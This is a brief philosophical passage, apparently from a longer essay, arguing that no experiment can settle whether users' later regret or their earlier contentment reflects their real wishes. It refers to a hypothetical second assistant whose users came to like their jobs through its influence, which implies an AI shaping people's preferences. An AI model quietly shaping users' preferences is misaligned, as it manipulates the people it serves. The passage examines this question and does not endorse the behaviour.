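No experiment on a network can settle whose judgement should count when a user's wishes change. Researchers could find out whether the second assistant's users regret their jobs after learning how they came to like them, but the researchers would still have to decide whether the regret or the earlier contentment better reflects what those users wanted.
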